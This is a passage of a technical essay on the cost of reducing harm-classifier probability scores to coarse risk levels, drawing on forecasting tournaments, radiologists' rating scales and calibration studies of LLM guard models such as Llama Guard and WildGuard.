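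With two bins, no forecast can score better than 0.0625. Superforecasters scored 0.032 or less on half of the questions, so rounding raised their score by at least 95% on each of those questions.

The means are much higher than the medians because they average percentage increases, which can be very large when the original score is tiny. Suppose rounding adds 0.06 to the scores on two questions, with original scores of 0.002 and 0.2. The increases are 3,000% and 30%, with a mean of 1,515%, although the average score rises by only 59%, from 0.101 to 0.161. The 562% in the table can't be the increase in the superforecasters' overall average, because that would raise the average from 0.093 to 0.616, and a forecast of 0.25 or 0.75 never scores worse than 0.5625. The medians better reflect what happened on a typical question.

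Ordinary forecasters lost less accuracy from rounding partly because it corrected some of their overconfidence. Friedman and colleagues measured the loss for each of the seven equal bins. In the lowest and highest bins, rounding improved the scores of all forecasters by 0.5% on the median question but worsened superforecasters' scores by 32%. In the middle bin, around 50%, the median losses were about 1% for both groups.

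### The cost of merging probabilities

The tournament figures mix the loss of information with errors of calibration. The loss of information alone has a simple formula. Suppose a message has a calibrated probability p of being harmful, and the filter reports q instead. The expected Brier score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is the score for reporting p itself, so reporting q instead adds (q − p)². If every message in a bin gets the bin's average probability as its q, the average of (q − p)² in that bin is the variance of p within it. Binning therefore worsens the average score by the average within-bin variance, with each bin weighted by its number of messages.

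If p is spread evenly over a bin of width w, its variance is w²/12. With k equal bins covering the scale from 0 to 1, w is 1/k, so rounding adds 1/(12k²) to the Brier score. The score before rounding is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6. As a proportion of that, the increase is 1/(2k²), or 12.5% for two bins, 5.6% for three, 3.1% for four and 1.0% for seven. Doubling the number of bins cuts the increase to a quarter, so the first few bins matter much more than later ones.

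Untrained individuals had similar mean losses, at 15.0%, 5.9% and 0.5% for two, three and seven bins. This is partly luck, because the formula assumes that forecasts are calibrated and spread evenly over the scale, but 19% of all forecasts in the tournament were exactly 0 or 1.

The formula extends to forecasts that are not calibrated. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (2008), show that the usual way of splitting a Brier score into parts leaves out two terms when an analyst groups forecasts into bins. Together, these terms give the cost of replacing each forecast f with its bin's average forecast:

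cost = 2 × (covariance of f with the outcome) − (variance of f)

Both quantities are averages within bins. For calibrated forecasts the covariance equals the variance, so only the variance remains, as before. In their example, 4,928 forecasts of whether the Pacific would be warmer than normal had a Brier score of 0.19. Putting all the forecasts in one bin raised the score to 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%. The two extra terms were substantial with five bins or fewer.

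### Which thresholds pay for the bins

An operator needs to know how binning affects decisions at one threshold, but the Brier score averages over all thresholds. Let t be an operator's threshold. The cost rule for thresholds lets us write the harm from a false alarm as t and the harm from a miss as 1 − t. If a harmless message scores s, every operator with a threshold up to s flags it, and integrating t from 0 to s gives a total harm of s²/2. If the message is harmful, every operator with a threshold above s misses it, and integrating 1 − t from s to 1 gives (1 − s)²/2. Each total is half the message's Brier score, so the Brier score is twice the harm from wrong decisions integrated over all thresholds.

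*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) proves this result with costs on a doubled scale, which makes the Brier score equal to the average cost. Flores and colleagues also state that the two are equal, but under their definition of cost they should differ by a factor of two.

The same argument shows which operators lose from binning. If a message's probability is p and its bin average is q, only operators whose threshold t lies between p and q change their decision, and each loses the distance between t and p. An operator whose threshold lies on the edge of a bin loses nothing, because every message in a bin is then on the same side of the threshold as the bin's average.

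If probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and rounded into two equal bins, an operator with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions as before. An operator with a threshold of 0.25, in the middle of the lower bin, must flag the whole bin or none of it, and its expected loss rises by 33%. The 12.5% rise in the Brier score summarizes the effect across all thresholds.

Adding levels can increase a particular operator's loss. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 has the same loss with two bins as with the fine score. With three equal bins, that threshold falls in the middle of the second bin, and the operator's loss is 11% higher than with the fine score.

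An operator can look for such losses with a Brier curve, which *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes as a plot of loss against threshold. The area under the curve is the Brier score. If the fine score is calibrated, its curve meets the binned score's curve at every bin edge and separates from it in between, and the gap at the operator's threshold is the loss caused by binning.

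### Merging 0.001 with 0.1

The Brier score gives equal weight to all thresholds, so it gives little weight to very low ones. Only a tenth of the scale lies below 0.1, but an operator that considers a miss more than nine times as bad as a false alarm has its threshold there. The logarithmic score treats low probabilities differently. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. Reporting q instead of p adds this to the expected score:

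p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of messages with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.1, and the filter outputs their average, 0.0505, for all of them. The Brier score rises by 0.00245. It would rise by the same amount for probabilities of 0.451 and 0.55, which are equally far apart. The logarithmic score rises by 0.0335 in the first case, almost seven times as much as the 0.0049 in the second. Merging 0.001 with 0.1 raises the Brier score by 5% and the logarithmic score by 20%.

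The logarithmic score is also an average of decision losses, but with different weights. Flores and colleagues show that it weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. This suits a filter for rare and very serious harms, where a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-ten chance call for different responses.

The logarithmic score can make rounding look better for an overconfident forecaster. A forecast of exactly 0 for an event that happens gets an infinite penalty, and rounding it to the middle of a bin prevents that. Friedman and colleagues avoided infinite penalties by changing forecasts of 0 and 1 to 0.01 and 0.99 before scoring. Even so, rounding to seven equal bins improved the logarithmic score in the lowest and highest bins by 7.5% on the median question for forecasters as a whole, but it made superforecasters' scores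 in those bins 55% worse.

In the lowest of the seven bins, rounding changes a forecast of 0.01 to about 0.07. This improves the expected logarithmic score if more than 3.2% of the events with a forecast of 0.01 happen, and the expected Brier score if more than 4.1% do. The rate was presumably below these thresholds for superforecasters and above them for many others, which would explain why rounding affected the two groups differently.

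### A filter for rare harm

Suppose a filter gives calibrated scores to 100,000 messages. It scores 98,000 of them at 0.001, 1,900 at 0.1 and 100 at 0.8. On average, 98, 190 and 80 messages in these groups are harmful, or 368 in all. The provider then replaces the scores with three levels of equal width, so the first two groups are labelled LOW. An operator that counts outcomes finds that 0.29% of LOW messages are harmful.

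The table compares three operators. The second column shows how many wasted reviews each considers as bad as one missed harmful message.

| Threshold | A miss equals | Reviewed with fine score | Reviewed with levels | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 499 wasted reviews | 2,000 | 100,000 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 19 wasted reviews | 2,000 | 100 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1 wasted review | 100 | 100 | None |

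The second operator would like to review the messages that score 0.1, because one in ten is harmful. The LOW label groups them with 98,000 messages that are nearly all harmless. The operator therefore reviews no LOW messages and catches 80 harmful messages instead of 270. For the first operator, the LOW average of 0.29% is above its threshold, so it must review every message, including the 98,000 it would rather skip.

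The Brier score rises by only 6.4%, because binning changes decisions only for thresholds between 0.001 and 0.1. The logarithmic score rises by 40%. The second operator's costs rise by half, an increase that neither score measures.

An operator that knows roughly where its threshold lies can average over that range alone, using a simple method from Flores and colleagues. For a range from 0.01 to 0.1, the operator raises every score below 0.01 to 0.01, lowers every score above 0.1 to 0.1, and calculates the Brier score. It then repeats this with the true outcomes in place of the scores and subtracts the second result from the first. In this example, the levels raise the result by 46%, which is much closer to what the second operator experiences.

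### Where to put the boundaries

The provider could have avoided the entire loss in this example without adding a level, by ending LOW at 0.05 instead of 0.33. The three groups of messages would then have had three different labels.

Varshney and Varshney (2008), in *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing*, work out the best boundaries in a more general setting. In one example, a referee knows that some players foul more often than others but can remember only a few categories of player. He judges an incident by combining his imperfect view of it with the player's category. Varshney and Varshney prove that with the best possible boundaries, an extra category never makes decisions worse on average. With many categories, the loss is proportional to 1/(12k²), the same pattern as for the Brier score.

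In their solution, categories are narrower where cases are common and where a small error in the probability is more harmful. The density of categories grows with the cube root of the product of these two factors. If errors are equally harmful everywhere but cases are eight times as common near 0 as in the middle of the scale, the categories near 0 should be half as wide as those in the middle.

The unequal bins of 2015 partly follow this principle, and they reduced the superforecasters' median loss from 10.2% to 1.7%. But the narrow bins at the ends left wider ones for "likely" and "unlikely". In the 2015 draft, the unequal bins worsened scores on 72% of questions, slightly more than the 68% for equal bins, even though their average loss was smaller.

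Operators whose threshold lies on a bin edge lose nothing from the rounding if they act on the score alone. But a human moderator who reads a flagged message is more like the referee, because the moderator uses the score to decide how suspicious to be before reading. An ambiguous joke deserves more suspicion if the filter scored it 0.3 than if it scored it 0.04. If both scores appear as LOW, the moderator may misjudge the joke wherever the threshold lies.

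### Objections to the tournament evidence

The project asked all forecasters for numbers, which Friedman and colleagues later rounded. Forecasters who had to choose one of seven words from the start might have thought about the question differently. Friedman and colleagues reply that an analyst who chooses "likely" must already have a rough position on the scale in mind. They add that words would be hard to score, since "high confidence" could mean 70% or 90%.

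This objection matters less for commercial filters, because a provider that labels a score of 0.954 as HIGH is also rounding a number that already exists. It matters more for annotators who choose a severity grade and for language models that must answer "low", "medium" or "high".

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, asked nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries to judge the chances that statements about world affairs were true. A random subset answered with the seven standard terms instead of percentages. Officials were overconfident with both the coarse terms and the percentages. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time. We can't tell from the survey which format preserved more information, because the words have no exact values to score.

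Midpoint rounding is a more serious problem for the size of the tournament losses. If the average probability in a bin differs from the midpoint, rounding to the midpoint adds the square of that difference to the within-bin variance. This term can be very large for a safety filter because most content is harmless. In the rare-harm example, the midpoint of LOW is 0.17 and the true rate is 0.0029. Reporting midpoints would raise the Brier score by 947%, while reporting the true rates would raise it by 6.4%.

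Friedman and colleagues repeated their analysis with the average forecast in each bin. According to the 2015 draft, this reduced the losses for most groups but left them statistically significant. The published article says only that the findings hold up, so the reader can't tell how much of the superforecasters' 562% would remain. An operator with enough labelled examples can replace each label with its observed rate of harm, and for that operator the within-bin variance is the relevant cost. (With few examples, wide bins make those rates easier to estimate.)

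Finally, the fine detail in some judges' forecasts may carry little information. The formula from Stephenson and colleagues shows that binning improves the Brier score when the covariance between forecasts and outcomes within a bin is less than half the variance of the forecasts. This means that within a bin, a forecast that is ten points higher must go with at least a five-point rise in how often the event happens, or the extra detail makes the score worse.

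The officials in the 2025 survey fail this test across the whole scale. Statements they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time, and those rated at 90% were true 57% of the time, so an 80-point difference in stated probability corresponded to a 25-point difference in how often the statements were true. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

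Rounding would help these officials, but recalibration would help them more. If a statement rated at 90% is true 57% of the time, the expected Brier score is 0.354. Rounding to two bins changes 90% to 75% and lowers the score to 0.278. Recalibrating changes 90% to 57% and lowers the score to 0.245. The statement also still ranks above those rated at 80%, as long as those are true less than 57% of the time. Officials can also partly correct their own overconfidence. A randomly selected group that spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not.

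The number of levels a judge can use therefore depends on skill. Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of bins into which each tournament forecaster's estimates could be rounded without a statistically significant loss. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, and the study's regression implies between three and four for a typical participant who was not a superforecaster. People who answered more questions had higher numbers, partly because more data make small losses easier to detect, so these figures are not fixed limits on what a person can distinguish.

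Econlib (2015), an economics website, quotes a stronger claim from a book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, that superforecasters lost accuracy even when their forecasts were rounded to the nearest 0.05. That is possible, but the loss should be tiny, because for calibrated forecasts spread evenly over the scale, sorting them into 20 equal bins raises the Brier score by about an eighth of one percent.

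The same passage reports that people who forecast in single percentage points were more accurate than those who used multiples of five or ten. This may be because skilled people choose finer numbers. In the regression by Friedman and colleagues, which accounted for skill and effort, people who avoided multiples of ten could not make use of significantly more bins than others. Extra digits did not make their judgments more precise, just as asking for three decimals did not improve language models' confidence scores.

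## Radiologists' rating scales: five categories against a hundred points

Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts that people had already given as percentages, whereas radiologists have used both coarse and fine scales themselves, in studies of how well doctors detect disease on scans. In a typical study, each doctor (a "reader") rates how suspicious each case looks in a mixture of healthy and diseased cases. The traditional scale has five categories, from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". In the early 1990s, some researchers began to recommend scales with about 100 points. Each rating can serve as a threshold, so a reader's ratings produce an ROC curve just as a filter's scores do.

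### Half a point for a tie

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain the AUC with one reader's ratings of 109 brain-clinic patients' CT scans:

| Scans | Definitely normal | Probably normal | Questionable | Probably abnormal | Definitely abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 normal | 33 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| 51 abnormal | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 33 |

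Pairing every normal scan with every abnormal one gives 2,958 pairs. The abnormal scan has the higher rating in 2,487 pairs (84.1%), and the two ratings tie in 310 (10.5%). Counting each tie as half a correct ranking gives an AUC of 0.893.

The area under the ROC curve is the same number if straight lines join the reader's four operating points to each other and to the corners of the plot. Each straight line represents flagging a random share of the cases at one level, and a random choice gets half of the tied pairs right on average.

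The same rule gives the AUC of the invented four-level filter. A random harmful message lands in a higher level than a random harmless one 83.1% of the time, and in the same level 13.0% of the time:

AUC = P(harmful higher) + ½ P(tie) = 0.831 + 0.065 = 0.896

The fine score has an AUC of 0.921. It keeps the order of every pair that the levels separate, and it puts about 70% of the tied pairs in the right order, whereas the half-point rule counts 50% of them as correct. The whole AUC difference of 0.025 comes from this 20-point gain on the 13% of pairs that are tied.

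### The same scans on both scales

Rockette, Gur and Metz published an early comparison in 1992. Five readers looked for abdominal masses in 95 cases, using both a 5-point and a 101-point scale. A later reanalysis, *Selection of a Rating Scale in Receiver Operating Characteristic Studies*, counts what happened to every pair of a normal and an abnormal case, 10,830 pairs over the five readers:

| Scale | Right order | Tied | Wrong order | AUC from these counts |
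|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8,802 | 1,222 | 806 | 0.869 |
| 101 points | 9,456 | 275 | 1,099 | 0.886 |

Of the 1,222 pairs that tied on the short scale, readers put 790 in the right order on the long scale and 312 in the wrong order. Another 668 pairs switched between right and wrong, which could not happen if readers had only refined their first ratings, so they must have judged the cases afresh. A second rating on the 5-point scale would also have broken some ties, mostly correctly. The fact that 72% of the broken ties went the right way is therefore not good evidence by itself that the finer marks contain information.

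The AUCs don't have this problem, because a fresh look should not raise the AUC on average, but the gain of 0.017 is small for an experiment of this size. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04 for one reader's AUC on 95 cases. Averaging five readers and using the same cases for both scales makes the comparison more precise, but chance could account for part of the gain.

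*Effects of the continuous and discrete confidence rating scales* (Hadjiiski, Chan and colleagues, 2005) found no gain from a finer scale. Eight radiologists and two trainees rated the chance of cancer from 1 to 100 on 253 pairs of mammograms, first alone and then with a computer's assessment. The researchers then sorted these ratings into 5, 10 or 20 categories. Without the computer, the average AUCs for 5, 10, 20 and 100 categories were 0.788, 0.786, 0.785 and 0.787. With it, they were 0.845, 0.843, 0.844 and 0.843, an improvement of about 0.06 on every scale.

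Coarse ratings can still make a study less precise. *Continuous versus categorical data for ROC analysis* (Wagner, Beiden and Metz, 2001) found in simulations that using five categories can reduce precision "by a large amount" when there is a single reader. The effect may be smaller with several readers, presumably because differences between readers add uncertainty that no rating scale can remove.

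In *Rating scales for observer performance studies* (Nishikawa, Jiang and Metz, 2010), eight radiologists read 300 screening mammograms, 66 of them with cancer, and rated them both on a 9-point scale and in the standard clinical categories. The AUCs were similar, but the confidence intervals were much narrower for the 9-point scale. Two of the radiologists used only three of the clinical categories.

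With 100 harmful and 100 harmless test messages, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.021 for the four-level filter, compared with about 0.018 for the fine score. An evaluator using the four levels would need about a third more test messages to measure the AUC as precisely.

### Smooth curves through a few points

The AUCs in the mammogram study by Hadjiiski and colleagues hardly changed, partly because radiologists often fit a smooth ROC curve instead of joining the points with straight lines. In the usual model, each reader's underlying suspicion follows one normal distribution for healthy cases and another for diseased ones. A program finds the two distributions and the cut points that best match the counts in each category, then draws the ROC curve that an infinitely fine rating would give.

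For the radiologist in Hanley and McNeil's study, the fitted curve gives an AUC of 0.911 (standard error 0.030), while joining the points with straight lines gives 0.893 (standard error 0.032). Hanley and McNeil explain that straight lines tend to underestimate the area when the true curve is smooth and the scale has only five or six categories.

The assumption of normal distributions is exactly true for the four-level filter, so given enough labelled messages, a fitted curve would recover the fine score's AUC of 0.921 from the four levels alone. The curve would also show a detection rate of 64% at a 5% false alarm rate, but a platform that sets a threshold on those levels can catch only 31%.

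Using the smooth curve is reasonable if the aim is to compare two scanners. A doctor can adopt a level of caution that falls between two categories, and the curve estimates how the doctor would perform with each machine at that level. A customer who receives only a filter's levels can't set a threshold between them.

*Ratings Paradigm*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an example with real data. One reader gave the highest of five ratings to 22 of 50 patients with lung disease and 1 of 60 without, a detection rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 1.7%. The fitted curve passes through a detection rate of 46% at a false alarm rate of 1%, which is more detection with fewer false alarms than the reader achieved. No threshold on this reader's ratings has a false alarm rate as low as 1%, except one that flags nobody.

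### When the curve fails

A 100-point scale was meant to make ROC curves easier to fit. Dawood, Todd-Pokropek and colleagues (1990), in *Optimal use of rating scales in ROC analysis*, complained that readers put most cases in the two extreme categories of a 5-point scale and few in the middle. They found that a continuous scale, on which readers chose a point with a mouse, helped the analysis.

A 100-point scale did not help in a study of CT scans of the colon. In *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014) describe ten radiologists who looked for polyps in 107 patients, 60 of whom had them. The radiologists could rate their confidence in each suspicious spot from 1 to 100, but they rarely scored anything they did not believe was a polyp. The researchers had to enter 0 for every patient without a score, and 0 became the most common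 value for every radiologist whose scores the paper shows.

Mallett and colleagues chose five of the readers to illustrate the problems, so these results are not typical of the field. The table gives AUCs calculated without a fitted curve and by two curve-fitting programs. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Method | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Reader 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
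| No fitted curve | 0.724 (0.048) | 0.737 (0.048) | 0.732 (0.048) | Not calculated | 0.589 (0.055) |
| First program | 0.814 (0.123) | 0.922 (0.073) | 0.887 (0.105) | Failed | 0.469 (0.141) |
| Second program | 0.814 (0.120) | 0.952 (0.034) | 0.887 (0.105) | 1.000 (no error given) | 0.641 (0.046) |

The first program could not fit a curve for reader 4, who had no false alarms. For reader 2, the choice of method changes the AUC by about 0.2, far more than most differences in AUC between two imaging tests.

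The methods differ in how they treat the zeros. Suppose a reader finds half of the patients with polyps and raises no false alarms. The other half tie with all the healthy patients at 0, so the AUC without a fitted curve is 0.75. Fitting a curve means assuming that the reader could have ranked the tied patients, and estimating how well from the few cases scored above 0. The median reader falsely flagged two patients, about 4% of the healthy ones, so that reader's fitted curve is extrapolated beyond a false-positive rate of about 4%.

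The guess can also go in the wrong direction. One reader had two false alarms, with confidences of 40 and 50, and a fitted AUC of 0.84. When Mallett and colleagues raised both confidences to 70, the AUC rose to 0.96. Making a reader more confident in two mistakes cannot improve the ranking, so an AUC calculated directly from the pairs would have fallen or stayed the same.

They recommend reporting detection and false alarm rates for the decisions radiologists actually make. They also borrow the term "virtual operating points" for the points on a curve that come from confidence scores rather than from clinical categories. If a filter publishes a fine score, these are real operating points, because the operator can set a threshold at any of them. The term is a much better fit for a filter that publishes only levels.

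### How many levels can a reader keep apart?

*Ratings Paradigm* argues that most of the hundred points are wasted on a human reader. It relies on George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of human judgment. In one experiment Miller discusses, listeners had to identify tones by number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but often made mistakes with five or more. Their answers conveyed as much information as identifying about five tones perfectly.

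On this view, a radiologist asked to use a 100-point scale first picks a rough level, such as 60 or 80, and then adds a little noise to please the experimenter. The chapter recommends six levels, which combine a yes-or-no answer on whether the patient has the disease with low, medium or high confidence in that answer. The yes-or-no answer also gives an unambiguous operating point. Even with six levels, the author expects the same reader to waver between neighbouring levels when rating a difficult case again.

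Unlike tones, which differ in only one respect, scans differ in many, and Miller pointed out that people can tell hundreds of faces apart. The chapter argues that rating a scan is still a judgment along one dimension, however complicated the scan is. It cites no measurement of how many levels radiologists can distinguish, because its author could not find one.

The abdominal study offers some indirect evidence that the finer scale captured real information. The five readers used 84 of the 101 values between them, and their AUC rose slightly, which pure noise should not have caused except by chance. But readers used the numbers differently. One reader's middle category corresponded to scores from 21 to 80, and another's to scores from 50 to 71. A score of 75 therefore meant "questionable" for the first reader and something worse for the second, so a single threshold on the score would correspond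 to different judgments for the two readers.

Other fields have not settled whether finer scales are better. *The range of confidence scales does not affect the relationship* reports memory experiments in which people said whether they recognized an item and how sure they were. Answers given with the highest confidence were right 97% of the time on a 4-point scale and 98% on a 100-point scale. In *How continuous is continuous enough?*, Yang, Sung and Chou (2026) note that some questionnaire studies found the most reliable answers at moderate granularity and others at fine granularity. They suspect that part of the conflict comes from methods that underestimate the reliability of continuous scales.

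None of this directly limits a classifier, which can reproduce its score to the last decimal even when that decimal is unrelated to harm.

### What the AUC leaves out

Even an AUC computed without a fitted curve can hide the loss in detection from coarse levels, because it averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0% to 100%. False alarm rates below 5% contribute at most 0.05 to the AUC, and they contribute 0.024 for the fine score in the worked example. A filter that ranked 5% of harmless messages above every harmful one, but otherwise matched the fine score, would catch nothing at a 5% false alarm rate. Its AUC would still be 0.897, slightly higher than that of the four-level filter, which catches 31% of harmful messages at that rate.

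Real screening data contain a similar gap. Mammogram readers in the United States use the BI-RADS categories, whose numbers are not quite in order of risk. *Ratings Paradigm* reproduces counts from a study by Barlow and colleagues of 469,512 screening mammograms, of which 2,402 were from women with breast cancer. The table orders the categories by cancer rate and shows the operating points calculated from the counts.

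| Lowest category flagged | Cancers per 1,000 in that category | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: highly suggestive of cancer | 840 | 0.01% | 8.3% |
| 4: suspicious | 166 | 0.4% | 22.2% |
| 0: needs more imaging | 32 | 9.2% | 79.7% |
| 3+: probably benign, immediate follow-up | 15 | 9.9% | 81.6% |
| 3: probably benign, later follow-up | 7 | 11.7% | 84.3% |
| 2: benign finding | 1.4 | 23.8% | 87.7% |

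The AUC is 0.885, but no threshold has a false alarm rate between 0.4% and 9.2%, because more than half of the cancers and nearly 9% of the healthy cases share category 0. If the false alarm rate can be at most 5%, the best threshold catches 22% of cancers. Also flagging about half of the category 0 cases at random would raise that to 52%.

The gap does no harm to a clinic that calls back every woman in category 0 and above, because the category boundary is also the clinic's threshold for calling women back. It would matter to a health service with half as many places for follow-up scans, which would have to ask the readers which category 0 cases worried them most.

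(Two of the researchers who studied rating scales, Jiang and Metz, have argued that BI-RADS data should not be used for ROC curves at all. One objection is that categories 1 and 2 both express no suspicion of cancer. Merging those two would slightly change the AUC, but it would leave the gap as it is.)

### Comparing two groups with *k* levels

A formula in Whitehead's *Sample size calculations for ordered categorical data* (1993) implies a more encouraging result about coarse scales in clinical trials. Suppose a trial compares two treatments and doctors grade each patient's outcome on *k* ordered levels. If patients are spread evenly over the levels, the grades keep about 1 − 1/k² of the information in a perfectly fine score. That is 75% for two levels, 89% for three, 94% for four and 96% for five. A trial with five levels therefore needs only about 4% more patients than one with a fine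 score.

The result comes from the variance within bins, as the loss in Brier score did. Rank all cases by the fine score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. These ranks are spread evenly, so their variance is 1/12. A level that contains a share *p* of the cases replaces their ranks with one average rank, which removes a variance of p²/12 for that share of cases, or p³/12 overall. The part of the variance that survives is:

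information kept = 1 − Σ p³, summed over the levels

With *k* equal levels, each *p* is 1/k and the sum is 1/k².

The formula assumes a small difference between the groups, large samples, and that the proportional odds assumption of ordinal regression holds for the two groups. Iannario, Monti and Scalera (2021), in *The number of response categories in ordered response models*, calculated results for some other situations. The last two columns below use their variances for equally used levels to show the information kept compared with 20 levels.

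| Levels | 1 − 1/k² | Two yes-or-no features | One strong continuous feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 85% | 66% |
| 4 | 94% | 92% | 77% |
| 5 | 96% | 95% | 83% |

When the features have a strong effect on the outcome, a scale with few levels loses considerably more information than the simple formula implies. Iannario and colleagues found that adding levels helps a lot up to about seven and little beyond ten. They also found that the positions of the cut points matter most when there are few of them.

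An evaluator testing a safety classifier is in a similar position to the trial designer. The AUC is the same statistic as the one in the standard rank test for two groups, so the formula describes how well an evaluator can use a score with few levels to detect that harmful messages tend to score higher than harmless ones. For a good classifier this difference is large, and the formula underestimates how many extra messages the evaluator needs. On a test set that is half harmful, it implies that the four-level filter needs 9% more messages than the fine score, but measuring the AUC equally precisely takes about a third more. Most evaluators can still collect that many.

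The formula also depends on how evenly cases fill the levels. The seven BI-RADS categories would keep 98% of the information if readers used them equally. But 76% of the mammograms were in the "normal" category, so the scale keeps only 56%, less than two equally used levels would. A filter on live traffic, where most messages are harmless, will often lose information in the same way. Evaluators can avoid this by testing on a mixture with more harmful messages.

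Even five equally used levels, which keep 96% of the information for comparing groups, can be useless to an operator. The top level contains 20% of all messages, so if reviewers can read only 5%, no threshold matches their capacity. The evaluator's test adds up evidence from pairs of messages across the whole range, so it loses little when some pairs tie. But the operator needs to separate messages at one point near the top, where all the relevant pairs may be tied.

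The best levels for one purpose can therefore be poor for the other. Suppose the provider instead puts the top 1% of messages in the highest level, the next 4% in the second, the next 5% in the third and the remaining 90% in the lowest. By the formula, these four levels keep only 27% of the information for comparing two groups. But the operator whose reviewers can read 5% of messages loses nothing by flagging the top two levels, because together they contain exactly the top 5%.

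## Grouping guard-model scores to check calibration

Operators can't check a probability of 0.73 against a single message, because the message is either harmful or harmless. They have to collect many messages with similar scores and count how many are harmful. Coarse risk levels make this easier because they already group the messages. Checking calibration is important for guard models because researchers have repeatedly found them overconfident.

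### Measured errors in guard models

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gap between score and outcome over bins of cases with similar scores:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |observed rate in b − average score in b|, summed over the bins b

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, and N is the total. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example in which a model outputs 0.2 for 90% of cases and 0.8 for the other 10%. The true rates are 0.3 and 0.6, so the ECE is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.11. The score is off by 0.2 for the riskier cases, but they add only 0.02 to the ECE because there are few of them.

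The score in this formula can be the probability of harm, but most studies of guard models use the model's confidence in its own verdict and compare it with the share of verdicts that are correct.

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured ECE with 15 bins for nine guards on 12 datasets. The averages ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first version of Meta's Llama Guard on prompts, and from 11.4% to 28.0% on responses. Several guards made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%. On prompts that attackers had reworded to get around safety rules, WildGuard had a high F1 of 92.8 but an ECE of 34.9%.

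More recent guards have similar problems. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guards on seven datasets. The average ECE ranged from 8.8% for the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, to 25.8% for the smallest Granite Guardian. The largest Qwen3Guard ranked texts best on average, but its ECE was 13.8%. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same ECE, at 12.7% and 12.6%, yet Llama Guard 4's average logarithmic score, which unlike ECE penalizes confident mistakes heavily, was more than three times as high.

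The two studies tested some of the same guards on the same datasets and got quite different values of ECE, in percent:

| Dataset | Llama Guard 3, Liu | Llama Guard 3, Lek | WildGuard, Liu | WildGuard, Lek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 14.5 | 7.7 | 19.8 | 8.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13.9 | 7.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| XSTest prompts | 13.9 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 32.3 | 26.6 | 23.2 | 12.7 |

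Differences in the bins, the instructions or the way each group extracted probabilities could all contribute. Whatever the cause, a published ECE is a poor guide to the error an operator will see in its own system. Training can reduce the error. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models to be robust to changes in wording lowered their ECE on BeaverTails by 35–40%.

In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Hu had six general-purpose language models judge about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and state their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 10. Hu compared this coarse score with a finer token score for the same verdict. For all six models, the stated confidence had the lower ECE (for example, 8.6% against 19.5% for Qwen2.5-7B), but the token score was better at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones.

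Temperature scaling also easily removed the coarse score's advantage in calibration. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half. The token score's ECE fell to between 3.5% and 11.8%, lower than that of the stated confidence for five of the six models.

### How the bins change the answer

ECE can be too low because errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose 500 messages score 0.6 and 80% of them are harmful, while another 500 score 0.8 and 60% are harmful. If all 1,000 messages are in one bin, the average score is 0.7 and 70% are harmful, so the ECE is zero. With a separate bin for each score, the ECE is 0.2.

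Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that the binned calibration error never exceeds the true error and can miss almost all of it. For any fixed set of bins, they construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In their experiments, a standard image classifier appeared to have a calibration error of about 0.02 after recalibration when measured with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice as large. Finer bins can hide errors too, so no finite sample can measure the calibration error of a continuous score without assumptions about the shape of the calibration curve. A score with a few levels has no such hidden errors, because all cases in a level have the same score.

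Too many bins cause the opposite problem. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated, so it is right on 90% of the cases where its confidence is 0.9. In a bin of 10 such cases, it might still be right on eight or on all ten, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy averages about 7 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from meteorology, which subtracts from each bin's squared gap the amount that chance alone would produce. With this correction, the number of labels needed to measure the error grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than in proportion to the number of bins.

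Even with ideal bins, ECE can understate the errors that matter most to an operator. If a guard flags 1% of messages with a confidence of 0.95 and only 30% of those flags are right, the flags add just 0.01 × 0.65 = 0.0065 to the ECE, less than one percentage point. The operator should check the top bin separately.

### Histogram binning

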